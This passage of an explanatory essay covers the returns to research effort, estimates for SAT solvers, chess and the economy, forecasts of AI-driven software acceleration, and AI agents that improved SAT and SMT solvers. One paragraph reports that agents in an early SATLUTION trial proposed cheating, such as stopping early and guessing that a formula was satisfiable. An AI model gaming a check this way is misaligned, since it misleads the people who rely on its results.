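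The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the left side is constant, so A^β must grow as fast as E^λ, and efficiency doubles r times each time effort doubles. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2, and efficiency quadruples each time effort doubles. If effort stays constant instead, efficiency keeps growing, and in the long run it is proportional to E^r times a power of the time elapsed. A field that had always employed twice as many researchers would therefore be 2^r times as efficient.

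People who study AI care about r because of what happens when efficiency feeds back into effort. Assume that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock c of computing. If they become twice as efficient, twice as many can run, so E = cA. Putting this into the law gives

(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β (r above 1) and falls if λ is smaller (r below 1). Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, that factor is 0.71. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months, the third takes six, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.4 years. With λ = 1 and β = 2, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Efficiency can't become infinite, so the equation must fail at some point, but the threshold at r = 1 holds until then.

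### Estimates for solvers, chess and the economy

The table gives Erdil and colleagues' estimates for six fields. "Authors" means the number of different people who published on the subject.

| Field | Period | Measure of effort | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
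| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish (chess) | 2013–2024 | tests run per day | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| US economy | 1948–2014 | research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |

The ranges in the first four rows are 90 percent intervals. The reinforcement-learning figure is about how much practice a program needs to learn a task, and the computer-vision figure is about how much computing it takes to train an image-recognition program.

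The chess program Stockfish has by far the best data. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform that records the number of tests completed each day, and they regularly measure how many rating points the program has gained. Erdil and colleagues converted rating points into computing time, with about 99 points equal to a doubling of efficiency. They had 255 measurements of progress and a daily record of effort. The two series rise and fall differently enough for them to estimate λ (0.39) and β (0.48) separately.

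A simpler way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish, that is 55 percent a year divided by 23 percent, or 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The ratio is reliable only if efficiency and effort have both been growing steadily for a long time. In the Jones law, efficiency grows even when effort is constant, which makes the ratio infinite whatever the value of r. The ratio is especially likely to be unreliable in young fields, because their researchers start out with many easy ideas to try.

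Erdil and colleagues also tested whether effort, as they measured it, affected progress. If effort had no effect, a result as strong as theirs for Stockfish would occur by chance about once in 250 times. For the US economy, the figure was about one in eight, so the data are only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity. Even for Stockfish, the cause could run the other way, since developers may run more tests when they expect to find improvements. The SAT and LP data are too sparse for this test.

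### What the SAT figure rests on

The SAT estimate uses a single data point on progress, a doubling of solver speed every two years from 1997 to 2018. Erdil and colleagues inferred this rate, which nobody measured, from two claims. The first, from the abstract of Fichte and colleagues' Time Leap Challenge, is that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The second is Moore's law, which Erdil and colleagues took to mean that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years.

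Moore's law would make the experiment's newer machine about 1,000 times as fast as the older one, but the real factor was probably nearer 20. If so, solvers also became about 20 times as fast in eighteen years, doubling in speed about every four years. Erdil and colleagues' simple ratio for SAT is 4.17, which implies that the number of authors grew by about 9 percent a year. With the longer doubling time and the same growth in authors, the ratio is 2.0.

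Their central figure of 3.54 comes from Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it with data. The starting range for r was very wide, with a 90 percent interval from 0.03 to 37.5. Updating on one data point narrowed that interval to between 1.28 and 6.90. The narrower interval takes the two-year doubling and the author count as given, so it leaves out the chance that either is badly wrong.

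The fitted value of λ, which has a median of 2.14, is another sign of trouble. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of SAT researchers would immediately make progress more than four times as fast. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that instead found that extra researchers add less and less because their work overlaps. Overstating progress or undercounting the growth in effort can produce such a high λ. But the interval for λ runs from 0.39 to 11.3, so the data hardly constrain it.

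Counting authors is also a crude way to measure effort. Erdil and colleagues used OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, to count everyone who had published on "Boolean satisfiability problem" or "linear programming". That count includes many people who use solvers to plan shifts or deliveries but never try to improve them. It may miss engineers at Gurobi or FICO who improve solvers but publish little. Most of the recent SAT Competition winners build on code from a few people, whose working hours nobody has recorded.

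It's hard to say which way this biases r. A count of solver developers alone might have grown faster than the number of authors because it started from a smaller base, which would lower r. If instead the same small group did most of the work throughout, r would be higher. The author count also leaves out faster computers, which let researchers test more ideas per day, so some of the progress attributed to people came from faster experiments.

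### Using integer programming instead

The LP estimate of 1.08 uses the ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured for LP solvers over about twenty years. The same study found a gain of about 50-fold for MIP, which Erdil and colleagues did not use. Since the simple ratio is proportional to the logarithm of the speed-up, using the MIP gain instead raises the ratio from 1.51 to 1.51 × ln 50 / ln 9, or 2.7.

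The table shows the result for other measures of progress from earlier sections. The MIP rows assume that the number of people working on MIP grew as fast as the number of LP authors, about 7.5 percent a year, because there is no separate count.

| Progress assumed | Simple estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| LP, 9-fold in 20 years | 1.5 |
| MIP, 17-fold in 20 years (one processor core) | 1.9 |
| MIP, 50-fold in 20 years | 2.7 |
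| MIP, 80,000-fold in 20 years (the rate implied by multiplying version-to-version gains) | 7.8 |
| SAT, 20-fold in 18 years | 2.0 |
| SAT, doubling every 2 years | 4.2 |

The MIP estimate therefore varies by a factor of four depending on the output measure, even before accounting for uncertainty about effort. The lower values come from measuring the speed-up only on models that old solvers could finish, and the highest comes from trying to include the models they could not finish.

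CPLEX provides a rough check on these ratios because researchers measured its progress over two successive periods. It became about 12 times as fast from 1997 to 2002 and 4.71 times as fast from 2002 to 2012. The simple ratio over all fifteen years is 3.7. As a ratio of averages, it ignores the slowdown, which suggests that improvements were getting harder to find. Fitting the Jones law to both periods, with λ set to 1 and the same growth in authors, gives a β of about 0.9 and an r of about 1.1. As with Stockfish, the simple ratio is about three times the fitted value.

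The result rests on only two periods and depends on how the studies treated timeouts. If the 2002 version would have needed a thousand times the time limit on the models that only the 2012 version solved, the second speed-up becomes about 22-fold and r rises to 2.7. The fast progress around 2000 also drew on a backlog of published theory, so some of the effort behind it came decades earlier.

### What a doubling of effort adds to problem size

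An r of 3.54 is a large return in terms of speed, since doubling research effort makes solvers 2^3.54, or about 11.6, times as fast. If each added variable multiplies running time by 1.307, the lowest factor proven for 3-SAT, this speedup lets solvers handle about 9 more variables in the same time. The gain is 3.5 variables if the factor is 2, and about 83 if it is 1.03, the factor measured on hard random formulas. Across the 90 percent interval for r, the gain at a factor of 1.307 ranges from 3 to 18 variables.

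Each later doubling of effort adds the same number of variables but needs twice as many additional researchers as the one before. At base 1.307, going from 100 variables to 200 would take about eleven doublings, or about 2,000 times the original effort. The number of SAT authors doubled about every eight years in Erdil and colleagues' data, so growth at that pace would add roughly one variable a year.

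If efficiency is measured by the size of instance a solver can handle, r is only about 0.13 at 100 variables, where doubling effort raises that size by 9 percent, and about 0.01 at 1,000 variables. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear whether A should be a quantity, its logarithm or its exponential. They recommend the version for which exponentially growing effort eventually leads to exponentially growing efficiency. For a solver with a fixed base, that means measuring efficiency by speed, but a user who needs to solve larger instances still gets only nine more variables from each doubling of effort.

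This calculation assumes research speeds up every instance by the same factor. The Jones law has only one number for efficiency, so it doesn't separate faster code from a technique that lowers the base of the exponential running time or, like symmetry breaking on pigeonhole formulas, removes the exponential growth.

### How models of AI progress use these estimates

The three researchers behind these estimates all worked at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. They wanted to know whether AI systems that automate their own development would improve at an accelerating rate, as they explain in an Epoch AI post for a wider audience, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* They think r for software research is plausibly above 1, but they give the most weight to the estimate for Stockfish, which is slightly below 1. They do not consider the data strong evidence that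 better software alone could cause runaway growth.

Epoch AI's main reason for caution is that research also needs experiments. In the equation E = cA, thinking is the only input, and more efficient AI systems supply more of it. If researchers must also test their ideas on computers, and the tests take as much computing as before, a lack of test results may slow progress. Epoch AI also points out that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because new machines let researchers explore more complex algorithms.

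A later model, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), includes experiments explicitly. It describes what happens after AI systems take over all AI research while the stock of computing stays fixed. Forethought, a research organisation, took Epoch AI's computer-vision estimate as its starting point and did not use the SAT figure. It then adjusted the estimate in five steps:

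| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
| --- | --- |
| computer-vision estimate | 1.4 |
| better training also makes AI systems more capable | 2.8 |
| methods applied after the main training run also improve them | 4 |
| computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| researchers no longer get larger machines on which to find new methods | 1.7 |
| software gets closer to its limits before full automation | 1.2 |

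The adjustments depend heavily on judgement, and each is at least about as large as the gap between the final figure and 1. Forethought puts the plausible range for r at 0.4 to 3.6. It also assumes that parallel research has strongly diminishing returns, so the time needed to double software efficiency changes slowly. At r = 1.2, each doubling at first takes about 3 percent less time than the one before. At 3.54, the SAT figure, it would take 14 percent less, and at Stockfish's 0.83 it would take 4 percent more. As software approaches its limits, r falls to zero and progress stops.

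With these assumptions, Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of recent AI progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years. Much of this acceleration comes from the initial speedup, when full automation makes software research 2 to 32 times as fast. If r were below 1, that speedup would still happen, but progress would slow afterwards.

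Critics of such forecasts object most often to the treatment of computing. Forethought's model multiplies the square root of research labour by the square root of computing for experiments. If computing stays fixed, r for AI labour is only half its original value. Historical estimates that leave out computing are also too high, because they divide progress by too little growth in effort.

The SAT data show how much this can matter. If machines became 20 times as fast over twenty years while the number of authors grew by 9 percent a year, total research input grew by about 12 percent a year on Forethought's formula. If solver speed doubled every two years, r is 3.0 for the combined input and 1.5 for labour's half, which is still enough for accelerating growth. If solvers instead became 20 times as fast over eighteen years, r for labour's half is 0.7, and growth would slow down. Both speed-up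 figures are readings of the same experiment, so the choice of reading determines which side of the threshold SAT solvers fall on.

Forethought replies that experiments may be less of a constraint than this suggests. The most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and the number of these that a laboratory can carry out has not grown much, since the runs grow along with its computing power. Forethought therefore lowers r only from 4 to 3 to account for the constraint. Ege Erdil, one of the researchers behind the original estimates, is more sceptical. Forethought reports that in 2025 he and a colleague, Barnett, doubted that an acceleration driven by software alone would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency.

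Another objection is that the law itself sets no limit on how much research people or machines can usefully do at once. With λ = 0.6, the value Forethought uses, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast from the first day. In practice, some experiments can't start until others have finished. Effort in SAT, LP and chess grew by some percentage each year, so the records from those fields provide no evidence about a sudden millionfold increase.

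### A SAT solver improved by AI agents

AI systems have begun to do solver research, and their effort can be measured much more cleanly than by counting authors. In an early system called AutoSAT, Sun and colleagues had language models rewrite the rules a CDCL solver uses to make choices. The result beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of instances and Kissat, a far stronger solver, on 4.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, went further and let AI agents edit entire solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, from the chip company NVIDIA, started with the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, including the winning version of Kissat and another version with symmetry breaking. In each cycle, one Claude language model planned a change and another wrote the code. If the new solver compiled and passed correctness checks, it ran on all 400 instances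 from the competition, and the agents used the results to plan the next change.

After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition instances, which the agents had not used. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344. On the same machines, the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 and the runner-up 331. The best evolved solver's lead of 13 equals about a fifth of the 66 instances that the winner left unsolved. That lead is a slightly larger share of the benchmark set than Kissat gained between its 2020 and 2022 versions in the SAT Museum's tests, which used different instances.

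Several details make the comparison less certain. NVIDIA tested its own system, and it used faster machines than the competition did. The faster hardware let AE-Kissat-MAB solve seven more instances than the 327 it had solved in the competition. If Yu and colleagues chose their three best solvers by looking at the 2025 results, the top score also includes some luck. They call AE-Kissat-MAB human-designed but also call it an "evolved solver" in one passage, which leaves some doubt about how its developers made it.

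Most of the improvement in the average PAR-2 score came in the first five to ten cycles, when the agents combined the strengths of the five original solvers. Later changes brought smaller gains, and the agents took about 50 cycles to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 instances. This slowdown doesn't show whether r is above or below 1, because each cycle involved roughly the same effort, and under the Jones law growth slows at any positive β when effort is constant. The agents also didn't benefit from their own progress, since a better SAT solver doesn't make a language model better at writing code.

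Eleven of the agents' solver versions crashed on some instances, four gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and nine were much slower than their predecessors. The checks caught these versions, and the agents did not build on them. In an earlier trial without human-written rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed outright and another 8 made the solver significantly worse. Some of the agents' ideas there amounted to cheating, such as stopping early and guessing that a formula was satisfiable.

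Yu and colleagues wrote the initial rules, the correctness checks and the program that ran the tests. They also stepped in when the agents got stuck on crashes or wrong answers. In the later cycles they chose the broad direction of the work, because the agents could write code but often lacked good ideas about SAT solving. The agents often struggled when left to run entirely on their own. SATLUTION's result therefore reflects the combined work of people and agents.

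The measure of success affected what the agents worked on. When their feedback was mainly the number of instances solved, they concentrated on unsatisfiable formulas. Yu and colleagues added PAR-2 scores after cycle 33, and the agents then shifted towards finding satisfying assignments faster.

The agents' most useful changes mainly combined or tuned known techniques. For example, the agents made the solver adjust how much time it spends shortening learned clauses, based on how well that has worked so far on the current instance. They also made it store watched literals in less memory. Yu and colleagues could not measure what each change contributed, because the agents had altered more than 10,000 lines of code and the changes depended on one another.

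### What the experiments cost

SATLUTION's language models cost $1,938. Testing the solvers took about 90,000 CPU hours, which Yu and colleagues value at $9,000 to $13,500 at Amazon's prices. They compare the total, under $20,000, with the months of salaries a human team would need, but they leave out the pay of the people who wrote the rules and guided the agents.

More than four fifths of the measured cost went on experiments. If the language models had been free, the project would still have cost at least 9,000 dollars. This fits Epoch AI's concern that cheaper thinking doesn't remove the need for testing, although better ideas could reduce the number of tests. To judge each change, the agents needed a full run on 400 instances with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, which took well over an hour even on 800 machines. Adding machines allows more changes to be tested at once, but doesn't shorten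 a single 5,000-second run.

SAT also suits this kind of automated research unusually well. A program can check every satisfying assignment and every proof, so an agent can't gain by giving wrong answers. Yu and colleagues found that without early checks, a single programming mistake could waste an hour and a half of testing. They consider the hand-built checker essential and leave building such checkers automatically to future work.

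The SAT Competition now puts AI-built solvers in separate categories, so a win in the main track no longer measures how much AI agents can improve a solver.

### A solver with no human-written code

SATLUTION started with some of the best solvers in the world. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) instead asked an agent to write most of an SMT solver from scratch. SMT solvers handle formulas that combine "and", "or" and "not" with statements from another theory, in this case equations such as f(x) = y. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all the new code, but the solver uses CaDiCaL for the purely logical part of the search.

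The new solver finished 7,468 benchmark instances within three minutes each, compared with 7,500 for z3 and 7,494 for cvc5, two mature solvers. But it was slower, coming within a second of the best time on 6,486 instances, compared with 7,491 for z3. The benchmark covers only one of the simplest theories that such solvers support.

The agent also found a way around one kind of exponential search. The formulas in question contain a long chain of statements of this form:

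either x₁ = y₁ and y₁ = x₂, or x₁ = z₁ and z₁ = x₂

The next statement links x₂ to x₃ in the same way, and so on up to x₁₀₀. A final clause requires x₁ and x₁₀₀ to differ. Both options in the first statement imply x₁ = x₂, and likewise for each later pair, so the formula is unsatisfiable. But a standard solver considers only equations that appear in the formula, and these equations don't, so it has to rule out all 2⁹⁹ combinations of options. The agent added a preprocessing step that lists the equations implied by each option and keeps those common to both. The solver then finished these formulas instantly.

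This kind of advance lets a solver handle much larger instances, but Janota and Olšák had done part of the work. They had noticed the difficulty, described the pattern to the agent and asked it to avoid the exponential search. Earlier researchers had also suggested other ways to deal with such chains.

The agent also made elementary mistakes. The first version it wrote could not handle "and" and "or", and its preprocessing failed to simplify t = t to true. The agent fixed most bugs without help once it had an instance that produced a wrong answer, and it wrote a program to generate such instances. It had the most trouble with proofs. Even after Janota and Olšák wrote an example for it to follow, an independent checker confirmed its proofs for only 285 of about 4,200 unsatisfiable instances. Most of the rest failed because the checker could not complete a step or ran out of time, and the researchers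 found no incorrect proofs.

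## How does the best result of a search grow with effort?

The Jones law of motion describes how progress gets harder as a field advances, but doesn't explain why. Several economists have explained it by treating research as a search. Each idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution of quality, and people use only the best idea found so far. The return on effort then depends on how quickly ideas become rarer as they get better, which is determined by the distribution's upper tail. With one kind of tail, a thousand times as many draws makes the best idea 32 times as good, while with another it adds only a fixed amount to the best idea's quality.

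### The best of N draws

Suppose researchers draw N ideas independently. The best one will usually be close to the level that only one idea in N exceeds. If the tail is exponential, the chance that an idea exceeds x is e^(−x), and setting N·e^(−x) equal to 1 gives x = ln N. For a Pareto tail with index a, the chance is 1/xᵃ, which gives x = N^(1/a). The table shows this level for four distributions.

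| Distribution | N = 1,000 | N = 1 million | N = 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| lognormal | 22 | 116 | 403 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 31,600 |

With the exponential tail, each thousandfold increase in draws adds 6.9. The first one doubles the quality of the best idea, and the second makes it only half as good again. With the Pareto tail, each thousandfold increase multiplies the best by about 32. A higher index means a thinner tail, so at a = 10 the same increase in effort only doubles the best. (The expected best is somewhat above the levels in the table. It is about ln N + 0.58 for the exponential tail and 1.77 times √N for this Pareto tail.)

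The tail of the distribution determines how large an improvement is, but not the chance of finding one. Charles Jones proves in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) that after N draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1 in N. He compares this to temperature records. If the climate isn't changing, each of the last thousand days is equally likely to be the hottest, so today has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting the record.

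The same search can have a Pareto tail or an exponential tail, depending on how people measure the result. Suppose the speed-ups from ideas for a SAT solver have a Pareto tail with a = 2. Trying a thousand times as many ideas then makes the best solver about 32 times as fast. If each extra variable doubles the running time, that solver can handle five more variables in the same time, and the next thousandfold increase in ideas adds another five. The solvable size grows with the logarithm of speed, and the logarithm of a Pareto draw has an exponential tail.

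### Steady growth from rarer discoveries

Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) used this kind of search to explain why American inventors were getting about as many patents as before, and productivity was growing no faster, even though research employment had risen sharply over forty years.

In his model, an idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The first idea always does, the second has a 1 in 2 chance, and the third a 1 in 3 chance. A thousand ideas therefore yield about 7.5 patents on average, and a million yield about 14.4. If the total stock of past research grows by 4 percent a year, each product gets a new patent about once every 25 years, regardless of the number of researchers. This explains the flat patent counts without any assumption about the tail.

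The steady growth in productivity does need a Pareto distribution. If the number of patents is constant, each must improve its product by the same percentage on average, however advanced the product already is. In the working paper behind the article, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum proves that only a Pareto distribution has this property. With a Pareto exponent of a = 2, a quarter of all record-breaking ideas are at least twice as good as the previous record, whatever that record was. With an exponential tail of mean 1, a new record beats the old one by 1 on average, which is a 10 percent improvement on a record of 10 but only 1 percent on a record of 100.

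Productivity growth in the model equals the growth rate of the research stock divided by a. If a = 2 and the stock grows by 4 percent a year, productivity grows by 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers stops rising, the stock grows by a smaller percentage each year and productivity growth falls toward zero. Kortum notes that econometric estimates of 1/a are generally below 0.1, so a thousand times as much research would at most double productivity. With such values, his model attributes only 10 to 20 percent of measured productivity growth to industrial research.

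Kortum's result is a special case of the Jones law with λ = 1 and β = a, so the returns to research effort, r, are 1/a. Erdil and colleagues' estimate of r = 3.54 for SAT solvers would then require a Pareto tail index, a, of about 0.28. A Pareto distribution with an index that low has an infinite mean, which is hard to believe for solver ideas. Either the estimate is too high or solver researchers do much better than they would by drawing ideas at random.

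Kortum's model leaves out several ways researchers could do better. In the model, they can't aim at a neglected product, and one discovery never makes the next easier. Kortum excluded such spillovers for simplicity and didn't claim they were unimportant.

### Recombining old ideas

Discoveries often make others possible, because an invention can become part of later ones. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones.

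The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs, and assumes that 1 percent of pairs produce something useful. Testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more. Growth looks roughly exponential for a few rounds and then speeds up sharply, with 1.6 million untested pairs by round five and 153 million by round six.

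At that point, the cost of testing becomes the limit. If each test costs $1 million, the entire American economy of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. That easily covers round five but only about a seventh of round six. From then on, extra combinations make no difference, and progress depends on how many tests people can afford. Since useful ideas raise income, and income pays for more tests, growth settles at a steady percentage rate. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

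Steady percentage growth depends on the success rate staying constant, which the model doesn't guarantee. Growth can stop if complicated ideas are harder to combine, or accelerate without limit if later inventions make good combinations easier to find.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) apply the same idea to the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people have combined and modified existing goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and this process was certain to produce a long period of slow change and then a sudden takeoff. This pattern matches the long record of income per person. But the model does little to explain why the takeoff happened in the eighteenth century, and income per person has grown at a steady rate for the past hundred years, when the model implies that growth should have been explosive.

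### How 2ᴷ recipes make up for a thin tail

In Weitzman's model, a combination is either useful or useless, so the number of combinations stops mattering once it exceeds what people can test. Jones instead gives each combination its own quality, as Kortum did, and asks how good the best one is. He calls the combinations recipes. K ingredients, each included or left out, make 2ᴷ recipes.

Suppose the quality of recipes has an exponential tail. The best of N recipes is then about ln N. Substituting N = 2ᴷ gives

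best ≈ ln(2ᴷ) = K ln 2 ≈ 0.69K

Adding one ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, because every old recipe can be made with or without it. Each doubling of the number of recipes drawn adds about 0.69 (the natural log of 2) to the quality of the best one, so that quality grows in proportion to the number of ingredients, K. If K grows by 2 percent a year, so does the quality of the best recipe, and steady growth no longer requires a Pareto tail.

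If the number of ingredients, K, rose by the same amount each year, the number of recipes would still grow exponentially, but the quality of the best one would rise by a fixed amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. In Jones's model, K grows by a steady percentage because the number of researchers does. If each researcher adds a fixed number of ingredients a year, doubling the number of researchers eventually doubles the quality of the best recipe, so r is 1. Growth still depends on a rising number of researchers, as in Kortum's model.

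The tail can be neither too thick nor too thin. The table shows what happens when K grows by 2 percent a year.

| Distribution | Best recipe grows in proportion to | Long-run growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto | 2^(K/a) | accelerates without limit |
| lognormal | roughly e to the power √K | accelerates without limit |
| exponential | K | 2 percent a year |
| normal | √K | 1 percent a year |
| Gompertz | ln K | a fixed amount a year |

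The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has an even thinner tail than the normal. Steady growth requires the chance of beating x to fall roughly as e to the power −xᵇ for some positive b. Many common distributions, including the normal, meet this condition, which is one reason Jones finds his assumption more natural than Kortum's. But the lognormal is also common, and with its tail Jones's model predicts explosive growth.

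### What it costs to test every recipe

Jones's result requires finding the best of all 2ᴷ recipes. The next table shows how long that would take a machine testing a billion recipes a second.

| Ingredients | Recipes | Best recipe (exponential tail) | Testing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 million | 13.9 | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 27.7 | 18 minutes |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 55.5 | 38 million years |

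Making the best recipe twice as good requires squaring the number of tests. At $1 million a test, trying every recipe that can be made from 24 ingredients would cost $17 trillion. Adding a 25th ingredient would double the cost to $34 trillion, more than the American economy produced in 2020. With 266 ingredients, there are about as many possible recipes as atoms in the observable universe.

If every test takes real resources, growth in Jones's model slows towards zero. A testing budget that grows by 4 percent a year doubles about every 18 years, and each doubling allows one more ingredient, which adds 0.69 to the best recipe. Similarly, a SAT solver that tries every assignment can handle only one more variable each time its computer doubles in speed.

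Jones replies that most recipes need no real test. When Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof reportedly objected that most combinations are like chicken ice cream, which a cook can reject without making. Chess grandmasters likewise often find the best move without examining billions of positions. If researchers spend time only on recipes that beat the current best, they have few to work on. A researcher who adds one ingredient a year doubles the number of recipes each year, which produces an average of 0.69 new records a year, however many recipes there already are.

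This moves the effort to an earlier stage. Somebody must still recognise the rare good recipe among an enormous number of bad ones, and the model leaves out the effort this takes. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought useless combinations almost never reach an inventor's conscious mind, which would mean most of the sorting happens unconsciously. Jones also suggests that research teams may have grown because evaluating complicated combinations takes more people, in which case the effort is already visible in the size of teams.

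Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl built a model in which researchers get worse at sorting combinations as the number of combinations rises. Progress in the model slows but never stops. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* reports that the three expect artificial intelligence to delay this slowdown but not prevent it. American patent examiners use more than 150,000 detailed technology classes, and the number of possible combinations of these classes has over 45,000 digits, so no machine could check every combination.

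### When one test rules out many recipes

How candidates are related determines whether a search has to check them one by one. All these models assume independent draws, so testing one candidate reveals nothing about the others. This assumption makes the mathematics easy but the search as inefficient as possible.

Suppose a cook with 40 ingredients finds that chicken and ice cream taste awful together, whatever else is in the dish. This eliminates a quarter of the 1.1 trillion possible recipes. A learned clause similarly lets a SAT solver rule out many assignments at once. In a simpler case, where each ingredient adds or subtracts a fixed amount of quality, the cook can find the best recipe in about 40 tests by trying the ingredients one at a time and keeping those that help.

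Real searches take between 40 and 1.1 trillion tests. SAT solvers illustrate this range, since clause learning removes almost all of the search on some formulas and very little on others. The number of possible combinations is therefore not enough to show that a search is infeasible for a person or a machine.

Similarity between recipes can also make a search less rewarding. If a million recipes fall into 1,000 groups whose members taste almost the same, the best of the million is only about as good as the best of 1,000 independent draws. With an exponential tail, its value is 6.9 instead of 13.8. Jones expects his result to hold if recipes quickly become less alike as they share fewer ingredients, but he leaves the question to later work.

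### Evidence from patents

Economists have tested the shape of the tail only indirectly, by counting new ideas. In Kortum's model, a Pareto tail produces a constant flow of record-breaking ideas. If the tail is thin, each record is a small improvement, so steady growth needs more and more of them. In Jones's model, their number rises exponentially.

The patent counts fitted Kortum's prediction when he wrote. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, and he cites similarly flat domestic counts for France, Germany and the United Kingdom between 1952 and 1990. But by 2019 American inventors were receiving 186,000 a year, and the US patent office was granting 390,000 in total. Jones points out that in Kortum's model the rise in patents would have made the economy grow about eight times as fast, which didn't happen.

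Legal changes since 1980 have made patents easier to get, so Jones also looks at other measures. Between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge, patenting rose in 121 of 129 technology classes. The number of academic publications has grown by 3.3 to 4.4 percent a year since 1970. The number of "breakthrough" patents, which researchers identified by comparing the texts of earlier and later patents, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. But it was roughly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002, so it didn't grow at the steady exponential rate that Jones's model predicts either.

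The test is weaker than it looks, because productivity growth in Kortum's model depends on patents per product, and the model holds the number of products fixed. If the economy has eight times as many kinds of product as before, eight times as many patents would leave growth unchanged even with a Pareto tail. Publications are also a poor proxy, since a paper doesn't have to beat the best existing idea.

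Some evidence also counts against thin tails. With an exponential tail, the gap between the best and second-best ideas stays the same size on average, so it shrinks as a percentage when both improve. Firms with the best technology should then lose their advantage over rivals, and their profit margins should fall towards zero, but large differences between firms persist. Jones acknowledges this and says his model needs a separate theory of why firms differ.

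### Evidence on recombination

The evidence that inventors combine existing parts is stronger. Jones cites a study of American patents by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, in which the share of patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the nineteenth century to more than three quarters in recent decades. More than 80 percent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents.

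*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) measured the ingredients directly in patented anti-allergy drugs. Chemists describe a small molecule by its functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine its properties, and a program can list the groups in any drug. From 1990 to 2010, 79 percent of new drugs combined known groups in a new way, and 13 percent contained a group that no earlier drug in the data had used. That second share fell over time. Drugs with new groups were worth more on average, judging by later citations and by how share prices reacted to the patents, at least among drugs that reached clinical trials.

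Teng then fitted a growth model to the data. Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80 percent in the short run and eventually to zero, because new ingredients become increasingly hard to find. This result depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data, and it covers one small group of drugs.

The drug data also don't show that the number of combinations people evaluate grows roughly as 2ᴷ. Laboratories screen up to millions of molecules at the start of a drug project, which is about the number of combinations that 20 ingredients allow. The data don't show the tail of the distribution either, because they include only molecules that somebody thought worth patenting. Measuring the tail would require the scores of the molecules that failed.

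## Does research have the same returns as solvers?

On hard instances, multiplying a solver's effort lets it handle only a few more variables. If research works this way, AI systems that think a thousand times as much as people will make only modestly more progress. Chess, weather forecasting and oil exploration appear to fit this pattern. But part of the pattern comes from the scales people use to measure results, and researchers sometimes get better returns by changing their method. A calculation from 2026 suggests that AI systems don't yet speed up their own development enough to keep it accelerating, although a different estimate of software progress would reverse that result.

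### Naam's argument against a takeoff

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam responded to the idea that an AI able to design a better AI would start a chain of ever faster improvements. He argued that interesting problems seldom scale linearly, and his main example was computational chemistry. A dollar bought trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, yet nobody could exactly simulate more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods took time that grew with the square of the problem's size.

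Naam calculates that if designing intelligence is also an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19 percent, and later gains would keep shrinking. Each factor is the square root of the one before (√2 is 1.41, and its square root is 1.19), and all of them multiplied together give 2, so intelligence would double overall. Other kinds of difficulty give very different totals.

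| Difficulty of reaching intelligence N | First gain | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N^1.1 | 88% | about 1,000-fold |
| N^1.5 | 59% | 4-fold |
| N² | 41% | 2-fold |
| N³ | 26% | 1.4-fold |

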